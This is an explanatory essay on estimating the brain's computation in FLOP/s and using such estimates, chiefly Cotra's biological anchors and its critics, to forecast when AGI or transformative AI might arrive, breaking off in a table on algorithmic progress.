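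If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is about right, a single AI chip can already match the brain's arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs roughly that many low-precision operations per second. But an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, and storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses takes 100 terabytes, so a developer would need over a thousand of them just to hold the numbers. Carlsmith warns about this, saying that we cannot determine from FLOP/s alone which computers could do what the brain does.

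### The objection from cellular detail

The low estimates assume that a neuron just adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. Many biologists think that neurons do far more. If they are right, the appropriate unit of computation may be much smaller than a spike, and the brain may perform much more computation than the low estimates imply.

The table shows how the choice of neuron model affects the estimate for 10¹¹ neurons. It covers only the step in which a neuron turns its inputs into output spikes. Most of the figures come from Carlsmith, and the last is extremely rough.

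| Model of each neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of an artificial network, updated every 10 ms | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 13,000 | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, with equations for the cell's electrical currents | 1.2 million | 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network fitted to a detailed simulation | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| The detailed simulation itself | 10¹³ | 10²⁴ |

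Much of the argument is about dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs. Dendrites can produce their own spikes, and in one study of living rats they spiked five to ten times as often as the cell body. A branch may therefore combine its inputs in a complicated way before passing on the result.

Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy and now runs Anthropic, suggested why processing in dendrites might not add much computation. Adding up the inputs to a neuron with 1,000 synapses takes 1,000 FLOP, and computing whether it fires takes perhaps 10 more. If the neuron has ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and performs a similar computation before passing the result to the cell body, the total rises only from 1,010 to 1,120 FLOP. Because dendrites form a tree, the number of these extra computations cannot exceed the number of inputs, so even in the worst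 case the total rises about elevenfold.

But this argument compares models that process all their inputs at every time step, and the comparison changes if the simple model calculates only when spikes arrive. A neuron with 1,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second, gets about one spike per millisecond, which the simple model can add with one FLOP. If a program must also check 100 branches every millisecond, at 10 FLOP each, it needs about a thousand times as much computation. The tree therefore limits the computation that dendrites add only if the program can avoid checking the branches constantly.

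David Beniaguev and colleagues supplied the best-known evidence that neurons are complicated. They fed random spikes into the 1,278 inputs of a detailed computer simulation of one type of large neuron from a rat's cortex. They then trained artificial networks to predict the simulated neuron's voltage and output spikes at every millisecond from the same inputs. Small networks failed, but in a 2020 draft the researchers reported a close match with a network of seven layers, each 128 units wide, which explained about 95% of the variation in voltage. In the version published in 2021, they gave a range of five to eight layers. Most of the difficulty came from one kind of channel, the NMDA receptor, whose effect depends on the voltage in that part of the dendrite. When they removed this effect from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

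Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to run. If every neuron in the brain needed its own such network, the total would be 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, around a million times his central estimate.

The machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers had reached a similar figure, about 10²¹ FLOP/s, in 2015. He argued that dendritic spikes make a single neuron comparable to a small convolutional network, and counted the operations that all these networks would perform. He called the result a lower bound because it left out glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), changes in gene activity and much else. He concluded that a technological singularity this century was unlikely.

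However, almost all of Dettmers's total comes from the cerebellum, which has about 80% of the brain's neurons but, according to Carlsmith, uses less than 10% of its energy. A very small number of people are born without a cerebellum. Some reports describe only mild effects on their intelligence, although other researchers dispute this and some patients are severely impaired. Because a few people seem to think fairly well without a cerebellum, Dettmers's figure is a poor guide to how much computation AGI needs, even if it is a fair estimate for the cerebellum itself.

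Glia and slower chemical signals probably add less. The brain has about as many glia as neurons, so even if each took as much computation as a neuron, the total would only double. A non-neuronal cell also uses only roughly 3% as much energy as a neuron. Neuromodulators are chemicals that change the activity of whole groups of neurons, and many spread slowly. A neuron that produces the hormone oxytocin releases a packet of it only once every few seconds. Changes in which genes a cell uses take minutes. A signal that changes every few seconds and affects a million neurons takes almost no computation to simulate, even if it is essential to thought.

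This is reasonable but not conclusive, because a slow change may result from many molecules interacting quickly, and a simulation might have to follow them all. Carlsmith accepts that his confidence comes largely from what computational neuroscientists emphasise, and that they may emphasise spikes because spikes are what their instruments can record.

### Simulating a neuron or doing its work

The strongest reply to the high estimates is that predicting a neuron in detail can take far more computation than the neuron contributes. Carlsmith illustrates this with Nvidia's V100 chip, which has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. An investigator who counted the transistors correctly but didn't know how the chip worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that it performs 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. That is 200,000 times the actual figure of about 10¹⁴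 FLOP/s.

The network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained had to reproduce the exact timing of a cell's spikes in response to random input. The brain may not need that precision. Carlsmith points out that a hurricane can't do the work of a supercomputer, even though it may take one to predict the hurricane. Beniaguev and colleagues also acknowledged that a smaller network might work, so their figure is an upper limit on the complexity of the simulated cell. As a test, they proposed training a single real neuron to do something that normally takes a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high estimates.

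The brain may also use many neurons to do one job. Recordings from local networks of thousands of neurons suggest that their activity varies in only about ten independent ways. Some of this redundancy probably compensates for noise, which a digital chip does not have. If a program can represent the group instead of each neuron, even Carlsmith's middle estimate could be much too high. But the comparison with a chip doesn't show whether estimates for the brain are too high or too low. A model that ignores dendrites might leave out something essential that extra speed could not replace.

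Another reply, from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), is that a computer can work in ways that neurons can't. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, so anything a person recognises within half a second or so must take no more than about 100 steps in sequence. A chip can carry out a billion steps in sequence every second. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one by doing the parallel machine's operations one at a time, but the slow machine can't generally imitate the fast one, because many calculations need the result of one step before they can start the next. Some tasks that take the brain an enormous number of operations should therefore take a chip far fewer.

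Today's AI systems benefit only partly from this, because their chips get most of their speed from doing thousands of operations at once. Models that reason at length before answering benefit more, because each word they produce depends on the words before it.

Yudkowsky also argues that there is no reason to expect natural selection to have produced the most efficient possible design for intelligence. He contrasts the brain with ATP synthase, a protein that helps cells to store energy. ATP synthase is close to perfectly efficient, but it has been evolving for over 1.5 billion years and nearly all life depends on it. Human intelligence is far more recent and far more complicated. He is therefore very confident that a human-level mind could run on fewer operations than the brain uses. His argument is persuasive that such a design is possible, but people would still have to find it.

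### How close is the brain to physical limits?

If the brain were already close to the limits of physics, there would be less room for a more efficient machine. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Carlsmith uses this reasoning in his limit method and thinks the brain's real requirement is unlikely to be higher.

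The brain seems to be far below this ceiling. If 10¹⁴ spikes reach synapses every second, the brain uses about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each, nearly 70 million times the minimum for one bit. Yudkowsky, who counts differently, estimates that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit.

In a 2022 essay, Jacob Cannell argued that such comparisons are misleading because a synapse does more than erase one bit, a reliable operation takes much more energy than Landauer's minimum, and the brain must also move signals along many kilometres of wiring. Taking this into account, he concluded that the brain is close to the best that any machine of its size and power could do. Critics pointed out that existing cables carry data with much less energy per bit than his formula allows. Cannell replied that such cables are too thick to connect billions of neurons inside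 a skull.

The critics' objection seems serious for a claim about fundamental limits and less serious for a claim about brain-sized machines. Neither claim has much effect on timelines, and Cannell himself has argued for fairly short ones. His argument concerns the energy used per operation, and a brain could use little energy on each operation while performing far more of them than a task requires. A data centre can also be much larger than a brain, and one that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains.

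### The roundworm test

Researchers can check which details matter by simulating the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. In 2020 Carlsmith reported that nobody had simulated a worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm simulation project, told him that no model captured even half of the behaviour the worm's nervous system produces.

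Researchers trying to simulate the worm C. elegans lack information rather than computing power. The original wiring diagram shows which of its 302 neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is or, in many cases, whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. Running a Hodgkin–Huxley model for each neuron takes under 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, which a phone can manage. Even giving each neuron its own seven-layer network would take only about 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which one gaming graphics card can manage.

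Later work suggests that some of the missing information is chemical. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from what the wiring diagram predicted, partly because neurons also communicate through peptides that they release outside their synapses. This is good evidence that these neuromodulators matter for copying a worm, but it does not show that simulating them would take much computation.

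Simulations have improved. In 2024 a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence connected a detailed model of 136 of the worm's neurons to a simulated body, which wriggled towards food. That year researchers also published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled almost the whole fly brain with very simple spiking neurons, and the model correctly predicted many of the cells involved in feeding and grooming. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built an artificial network with the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained its unknown values on a motion-detection task. Many of the artificial neurons then responded to images much as the real ones do.

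These results give some support to the view that simple neuron models are enough, although feeding, grooming and motion detection are a small part of what a fly does. They are still far from an emulation of a human brain. In 2025 a large collaboration published the wiring of one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, which contains about half a billion synapses. A human brain has more than a million times that volume.

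Forecasters with short timelines treat emulation as a separate route to AGI and expect it to be slower. Emulating a brain requires measuring that particular brain and finding out which details can be left out. Developers who train a network don't have to do either, because training sets the connection strengths and they only need to test whether the system performs well.

The worm is more of a problem for estimates like Carlsmith's. He assumes that fairly simple models of neurons could reproduce everything a human brain can do, but nobody has yet confirmed that such models can reproduce everything the worm's 302 neurons do.

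## Can a compute estimate based on biology date AGI?

To get a date from the brain's FLOP/s, a forecaster also needs to know how much training a machine would take and when a developer could pay for it. Hans Moravec left out training when he predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in about 2010. He chose that date because he expected supercomputers to perform 10¹³ operations per second by then. They did, but nobody had the software to make one intelligent. By 1999 he had moved his date to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Ray Kurzweil used similar reasoning in about 2000 and expected AGI in the late 2020s.

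Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to supply the missing steps by estimating how much compute it would take to train a single transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, and in what year someone would be able to afford it. She did not think biology pointed to a single compute estimate, so she used six and assigned a probability to each.

### From a brain to a training run

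Nearly two-thirds of the probability is on networks about as powerful as a brain. Cotra estimates their training compute in four steps:

1. The brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A machine would probably have a less efficient design, so she allows it ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience.
2. Networks in 2020 performed a fairly steady number of FLOP per parameter. At that ratio, a network this powerful would have around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
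3. Larger networks need more examples. Her scaling law gives about 10¹³ examples for a network of this size.
4. Each example lasts for *H* seconds before the network gets a useful signal about how well it did. This is the horizon length.

training FLOP = 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ × *H* = 10²⁹ × *H*

Her medians are three to thirty times higher than this formula gives, probably because she combined whole probability distributions instead of multiplying the middle values.

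Horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A network that predicts text gets a signal at every word, so *H* is about a second or less. A network that runs research projects might get no signal for a year, until a project succeeds or fails. Some researchers told her that nearly all the training could use short examples, because learning to predict what comes next gives a network concepts it can reuse in longer tasks. Others thought that a transformative model must learn how to pick up new skills over months, which only long examples would teach it. Even if only 1% of examples last a year and the rest last a second, the average is more than three and a half days.

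She also calculated the average horizon if longer examples become steadily rarer. Suppose a fraction *q* of the examples teach one-second skills, the same fraction of the remainder teach ten-second skills, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 4.4 years if *q* is 20%, but 15 minutes if *q* is 80%, which reduces the training compute by a factor of about 150,000. Nobody knew the right value of *q*, so Cotra divided the possible horizons into three ranges and treated each as a separate anchor. The table lists all six anchors, with her probability that each describes the minimum compute needed.

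| Anchor | Main assumption | Median training compute | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A machine learns about as efficiently as a child, with an allowance for worse design | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes per example | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | One parameter per byte of the human genome, 1 to 32 years per example | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
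| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years per example | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animal nervous systems have performed | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

### Lifetime, genome and evolution

A person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Cotra thought a machine would need about a thousand times more, because existing systems learned much less efficiently than people. By her count, GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, was trained for 10,000 lifetimes. She also reasoned that if 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP were enough, some company would have built a transformative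 model already, since AlphaStar's training had cost only about $1 million. That argument led her to raise the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP and was one reason she gave the anchor a weight of only 5%.

The genome anchor assumes a network with 750 million parameters that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience. Each parameter would then take part in millions of operations at every step, instead of between one and a hundred. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a network soon. She found it more plausible that the genome's size indicates how much a network must learn from long examples, with short examples teaching it the rest. But this hypothesis implied that a model a fraction of the size of a mouse's brain could learn a new video game as quickly as a person, and would cost a couple of million dollars. Nobody had managed to build one, which she counted as evidence against the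 hypothesis.

The evolution anchor covers the possibility that researchers have no better method than natural selection. Cotra assumes that animals have had neurons for about 10¹⁶ seconds, that about 10²¹ animals were alive at a typical moment, and that each performed about 10⁴ FLOP/s, the same as a nematode worm. Multiplying these gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. Nematodes are so numerous that, on her figures, those alive today together perform slightly more computation than all human brains.

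Critics have called it absurd to count the worms, since an individual nematode's nervous activity has no obvious connection to human intelligence. A more serious objection is that rerunning evolution would require simulating bodies and surroundings as well as neurons, which could raise the compute needed by many orders of magnitude. The selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom describe also applies. If only one in a million planets with animals produces human-level intelligence, rerunning evolution until it succeeded would take about 10⁴⁷ FLOP on average.

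Engineers seem to do far better than natural selection. Cotra points out that AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than the world's animals perform in a second. If its training had been only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first tiny animals with neurons.

### When could someone afford it?

Cotra then forecast how much compute a developer could buy and how quickly the amount required would fall as methods improved. She expected the price of compute to halve every two and a half years, and the compute needed for a transformative model to halve roughly every two to three years. She thought the cost of the largest training run would rise to about $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. In her forecast, all of these trends eventually level off. The chance that TAI is affordable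 in a given year is the chance that the compute required is less than the compute available.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander summarised the result as a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, notes that Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought a median as early as 2040 or as late as 2080 was defensible, and in 2022 she moved her own to 2040.

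A simplified version shows which assumptions matter most. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, here since 2020. The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10²³ FLOP. Alexander, in his later retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, says that Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. At a constant rate, developers would reach three possible requirements in these years:

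| Compute required with 2020 algorithms | 3.6-fold growth a year | 10.7-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 12.6 years (2033) | 6.8 years (2027) |
| 10³³ FLOP | 18.0 years (2038) | 9.7 years (2030) |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 23.4 years (2043) | 12.6 years (2033) |

Raising the requirement a millionfold delays AGI by about eleven years at the slower rate and six at the faster one. An error about growth can therefore shift the date as much as a millionfold error in the requirement. The anchors' medians differ by more than a millionfold, running from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, a range that takes 23 years to cross at the slower rate and almost 13 at the faster.

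Cotra expected spending to rise very quickly until 2025 and much more slowly afterwards. Multiplied together, her assumptions for the later period give growth of only about 2.5-fold a year, and the ceilings reduce it further. This helps explain why her median was 2052. At a constant 3.6-fold a year, developers would reach the medium-horizon median in 2041.

### The milestone has already passed

The optimist in Kokotajlo's essay expected AGI within a few years of the human-brain-human-lifetime (HBHL) milestone. In compute, this is the unadjusted lifetime figure:

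10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Training GPT-3 in 2020 took less compute than this. Google's language model PaLM had passed it by 2022, using about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP according to Epoch AI. The largest training runs of 2025 used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, over a hundred lifetimes' worth. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s puts one lifetime between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP, so developers have passed the milestone even at the top of his range. They have yet to reach it only if the brain performs far more computation than he thinks likely. For example, if every neuron performs as much computation as a seven-layer network, a lifetime comes to about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

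PaLM did not transform the world, so a lifetime's worth of compute is not sufficient by itself. The optimist allowed a few years for the details, but more than four have now passed. This is some evidence against him, though not much against Cotra, who thought 10²⁴ FLOP was very unlikely to be enough.

He could also reply that nobody has trained a network the size of a brain, which the milestone requires. The brain has 100 to 1,000 times as many synapses as a trillion-parameter model has parameters. Developers could afford to train a network of 10¹⁴ parameters on a billion tokens, about one for each second of a human lifetime, but they don't because a smaller network with more data performs far better. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a network of that size would need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens and about 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from its 2025 level,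 the first such run will come in about 2031. The milestone is therefore either several years in the past or several years away, depending on whether the network is trained on a human lifetime of data or on 20 tokens per parameter.

The same rule gives about 10³¹ FLOP for the network of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters Cotra assumed, which matches her short-horizon median. The agreement is partly coincidental, because she assumed far fewer examples but made each one longer.

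### Shorter forecasts from the same materials

Kokotajlo recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, replacing her values with his own, and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked him why he did not admit that the intuition comes first, if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050. He answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, but he accepted that people often fit models to what they already believe.

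In another 2021 essay, Kokotajlo asked what researchers could build with a trillion times more compute, or about 10³⁵ FLOP, but only the algorithms of 2020. Cotra's probabilities imply roughly even odds that this would be enough for TAI. Kokotajlo thought the odds were much better. He described projects researchers could attempt with that much compute, such as training an enormous network on a huge library of video games, or rerunning a version of evolution. He also thought the probability should be spread fairly smoothly over the orders of magnitude between existing levels of compute and 10³⁵ FLOP.

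Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that 10³⁵ FLOP is enough and spreads that probability evenly over the twelve orders of magnitude above 10²³. Half of it, or 40%, then falls below 10²⁹ FLOP. At 3.6-fold growth, developers would reach 10²⁹ FLOP in 2031, which fits a median in the early 2030s fairly well. At the actual growth rate, they reached it in about 2026. AGI had not arrived by then, which is mild evidence against an even spread and for putting more of the probability at higher levels.

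Jacob Cannell dropped the horizon lengths. His 2022 essay on "cumulative optimization power" compares brains and artificial networks by net training compute, the total operations each performs while it learns. For an animal, this is roughly the brain's FLOP/s multiplied by the time it spends learning. Cannell argued that this total accounts for the relative abilities of successful brains and networks. Since training runs were approaching the human total, he gave AGI about a 75% chance by 2032.

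His argument needs a common scale of ability for animals and programs, and nobody has a good one. Their ranking can also depend on whether we compare the computation used to run them or to train them. GPT-3 uses about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, somewhat less than a mouse's brain performs in a second on Cotra's figures. But a mouse's brain performs only about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a two-year life, and GPT-3's training took over a thousand times as much. It is hard to say which comparison is closer to the truth, because GPT-3's abilities, such as writing an essay, are so unlike a mouse's, such as finding its way around a house. In 2020 Cotra thought her framework implied that the models of the time were somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice. She found this "not obviously inconsistent" with what people saw, and such comparisons can't support a much stronger conclusion.

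Cannell can reply that GPT-3 learned only language, so it should be compared with the parts of the brain that handle language. This seems fair, but it lets him choose the part of the brain after seeing what the network can do. He also limits the claim to successful systems, which excludes networks that used a lot of compute and learned little. Long-finned pilot whales are another problem for the claim, because they live for decades and appear to have more neurons in the neocortex than people do. On a simple count, their net training compute should be at least close to ours.

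### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he tells an imagined Moravec that the date of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how fast knowledge of intelligence is improving, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of the available computing power, but he knew almost nothing about how much AGI would require. Yudkowsky argues that ignorance of any one of the three is enough to ruin the forecast.

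He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were known to be true, nobody could use it to predict when the world will end, because nobody knows the current minimum. Similarly, a forecaster can know exactly how fast compute is growing and still have no idea when AGI will arrive.

Cotra allows for improving knowledge by starting from the algorithms of 2020 and lowering the compute requirement each year. But she had no direct way to measure how much compute AGI would need with the 2020 algorithms, so she adjusted an estimate of the brain's computation, even though the brain does not run those algorithms. Yudkowsky objects that brains and AIs use computation so differently that the brain's total is a poor guide to the AI's. He bases this partly on the difference in serial speed between neurons and chips.

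Yudkowsky illustrates the point with energy. Nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. Lifetime energy use is no better a guide. Over 10⁹ seconds, a brain uses 2 × 10¹⁰ joules, which a 100-megawatt data centre uses in 200 seconds. An "energy anchor" would have put AGI decades in the past. It fails because computers and brains turn energy into thought at very different rates, and Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of FLOP.

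The analogy is a strong argument against treating the brain's total compute as a requirement for AGI, but a weaker one against measuring progress in compute. Loss falls fairly predictably as developers add compute, whereas supplying more electricity to the same chips has no such effect. Compute therefore gives some indication of how quickly AI is improving, even if we can't use the brain to estimate how much compute will be enough for AGI.

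Yudkowsky also doubted that researchers would still be using anything like 2020's methods in 2050. If the existing approach needed thirty years to reach AGI, he expected someone to invent a better one first. He was also suspicious of any thirty-year forecast, because the writer Charles Platt had long ago observed that people tend to put AI thirty years away whenever anyone asks. Platt's observation is a reason to check Cotra's working carefully, but it doesn't show that any particular step is wrong.

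### Bounding the date

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique concerned assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made about how developers would build transformative AI. In the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the weaknesses that people had pointed out to him, but still found the method useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive.

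On this reading, Cotra estimated when an unusually wasteful method, training one giant model, would become affordable. If that method would work and someone can pay for it by 2050, TAI will probably arrive by then, or earlier if researchers find a cheaper method. Epoch AI calls this a "soft upper bound". Yudkowsky's expectation of new methods supports the bound, because a better method could only make TAI arrive sooner.

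The bound depends on the claim that brute force would eventually work. Cotra gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount of compute or less would be enough, and 90% for the evolutionary amount. A sceptic who thinks some essential idea is missing, and that compute can't replace it, will reject both figures. The bound also assumes that developers can get enough data and suitable training environments, which more chips don't automatically provide.

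Karnofsky's reply is a better defence of the method than of the 2050 date. An upper bound of 2050 would be compatible with AGI in 2027, so nobody could use it to argue that AGI was decades away. But Cotra did offer 2050 as her median for TAI, after judging that the reasons to expect it earlier or later roughly cancelled out, so people were right to treat it as her prediction.

### What went wrong by 2026

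In 2026 Alexander returned to the forecast on Astral Codex Ten. He thought Cotra had been right about the things her critics doubted most. AI had improved fairly smoothly and mainly through more compute, and her estimates of spending and chip prices had been close. Her biggest error was expecting better methods to make training only about 30% more efficient each year. Alexander uses an estimate of 200%, a threefold gain. By her own account she had researched this part of the model least, and she had relied mainly on one study of image recognition and then assumed slower progress than it found.

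Alexander takes his figures from John Crox's 2025 report card on a later model by Tom Davidson. Davidson kept Cotra's method for estimating the compute required and added the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research. Alexander reports that when Crox put recent growth rates into this model, it gave a date of about 2030 for AGI. This makes it look as if correcting one or two numbers was enough to fix the forecast.

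That is a little too generous, because Crox changed two things. Faster growth alone moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. He reached around 2030 by also assuming that the systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This lowered the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a factor of 5,000. He admitted that the 2.5% figure was hard to support with data. So part of the improvement came from replacing the biological estimate with a guess about what current systems can do.

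The growth figures are uncertain too. Crox compared about 12-fold actual growth with 2.5-fold in Davidson's original model, whereas Alexander gives 10.7 and 3.6. Alexander also gives 3.6 as the actual growth in physical compute before any gain from better methods, so its use as the assumed growth may be a mistake. If Cotra's assumption was nearer 2.5, she underestimated growth by even more than Alexander suggests.

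The recent growth in spending also cannot continue for long. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023, and that this spending was growing fourfold a year. Two more years of growth at that rate would bring it to about $640 billion a year, roughly 2% of American GDP. Cotra expected growth to slow as spending approached a limit of this kind. She may have been right about that but wrong about how much spending would grow first.

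Alexander also argues on Astral Codex Ten that the short-horizon anchor is no longer plausible, because METR has found that AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours, and these systems are not AGI. This seems to confuse two quantities. METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person, whereas Cotra's horizon length is the wait for a useful training signal. Developers train language models mostly to predict the next token, which is a very short horizon in her sense, yet the models have learned to do some tasks that take people hours. If anything, this is evidence for the short-horizon anchor, although developers now add reinforcement learning on longer tasks.

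A reader, David Schneider-Joseph, raised a different problem in a comment that Alexander highlighted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra needed to estimate how much less efficient the algorithms of 2020 were than a brain. She partly relied on comparisons between machines and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys or solar panels and leaves, which suggested that human designs are about 300 times worse. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons are not specific to 2020, so a forecaster could have used them in 2000 or 2040 and got nearly the same answer.

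This matters because Cotra then reduces the requirement for every year after 2020. If the comparison fits the algorithms of some other year, she started the reduction in the wrong year. A twenty-year error changes the requirement by a factor of about 250 at her assumed rate of progress, and by a factor of more than three billion if efficiency triples each year. She did have some evidence tied to 2020, since she also compared AlphaStar and GPT-3 with bees and settled on an estimate that a machine would be only ten times less efficient than a brain. But those comparisons were subjective, and Alexander wondered whether everyone had missed the problem.

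Other critics reject his verdict entirely. They judge a forecast by its accuracy, so they value a long report with a wrong date less than an informal argument with a better one. They also object to his remark that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, leaving the sensible ones in the middle. One critic imagines an economist whose average forecast for next year's growth is reasonable but includes a 10% chance that Christ returns and a 10% chance that aliens share their technology. The average might be fine, but most people would stop trusting the economist's other estimates.

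These critics are right that a plausible average does not validate the method, as the early forecasts also show. Kurzweil and Legg reached the late 2020s with a much cruder calculation than Cotra's, and Moravec used a similar one to reach 2010 and then 2040. But it is too early to say that Cotra's date was wrong. AGI has not arrived, and so far her median conflicts only with what forecasters now expect. If AGI arrives by 2031, she will have given a 10% chance to something that happened. Someone who had said 50% would deserve five times as much credit for that prediction, but this would not prove that her method was worthless. Yudkowsky offered few numbers to compare with hers, though he did bet at even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

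Events since 2020 have mostly tested her assumptions about growth, not the anchors. The anchors will get a better test when developers reach her median compute estimates. If effective compute keeps growing at the rate Alexander gives, that will happen in about 2028 for the short-horizon median and about 2031 for the medium-horizon median.

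## Can algorithmic progress substitute for knowledge of the brain?

Researchers improve AI methods mostly by trying changes and keeping the ones that work. Forecasters with short timelines argue that this process can find whatever design ideas are still needed for AGI. Better methods raise effective compute, just as extra chips do. If methods improve severalfold every year while the number of chips also grows, developers should reach AGI without anyone working out how the brain produces intelligence.

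The argument depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which nobody knows with any precision. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published estimates range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their margins of error.

### How researchers measure better methods

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by choosing a level of performance and tracking how much compute developers need to reach it over time. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, found that by 2019 a developer could match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, with 44 times less compute. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that this is equivalent to doubling effective compute every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold growth a year. Cotra based her lower figure of about 1.3-fold on Hernandez and Brown's result.

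Language models seem to have improved faster. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of systems from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year, halving roughly every eight months.

A long-run comparison is difficult because models soon get nearly full marks on any one test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They assumed that a model scores about 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability, and that its score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. They then related capability to training compute:

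capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the capability a model gains from extra compute, and *b* represents the quality of its methods, including its data. Estimates of *k* came from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a family differ in size but use the same methods. On average, *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

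That answer depends heavily on *k*. The Llama 2 family alone gives fourfold progress a year, while Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. They differ because the formula attributes more of the observed improvement to methods when compute appears to add less capability. Across the families, the plausible range is from no progress to fiftyfold progress a year.

The highest of these estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each capability level, MIRI's analyst took the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with the least compute so far and drew a line through them. The median line gives 16-fold progress a year, and an average weighted by the analyst's judgement gives about 60-fold. For the following year, the analyst expected about 20-fold,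 with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

These differences become enormous as they compound. The table's last column shows how long physical compute, growing fivefold a year, would take to provide the same gain.

| Basis for the rate | Gain per year | Gain over five years | Equivalent growth in physical compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3-fold | 3.7-fold | 0.8 years |
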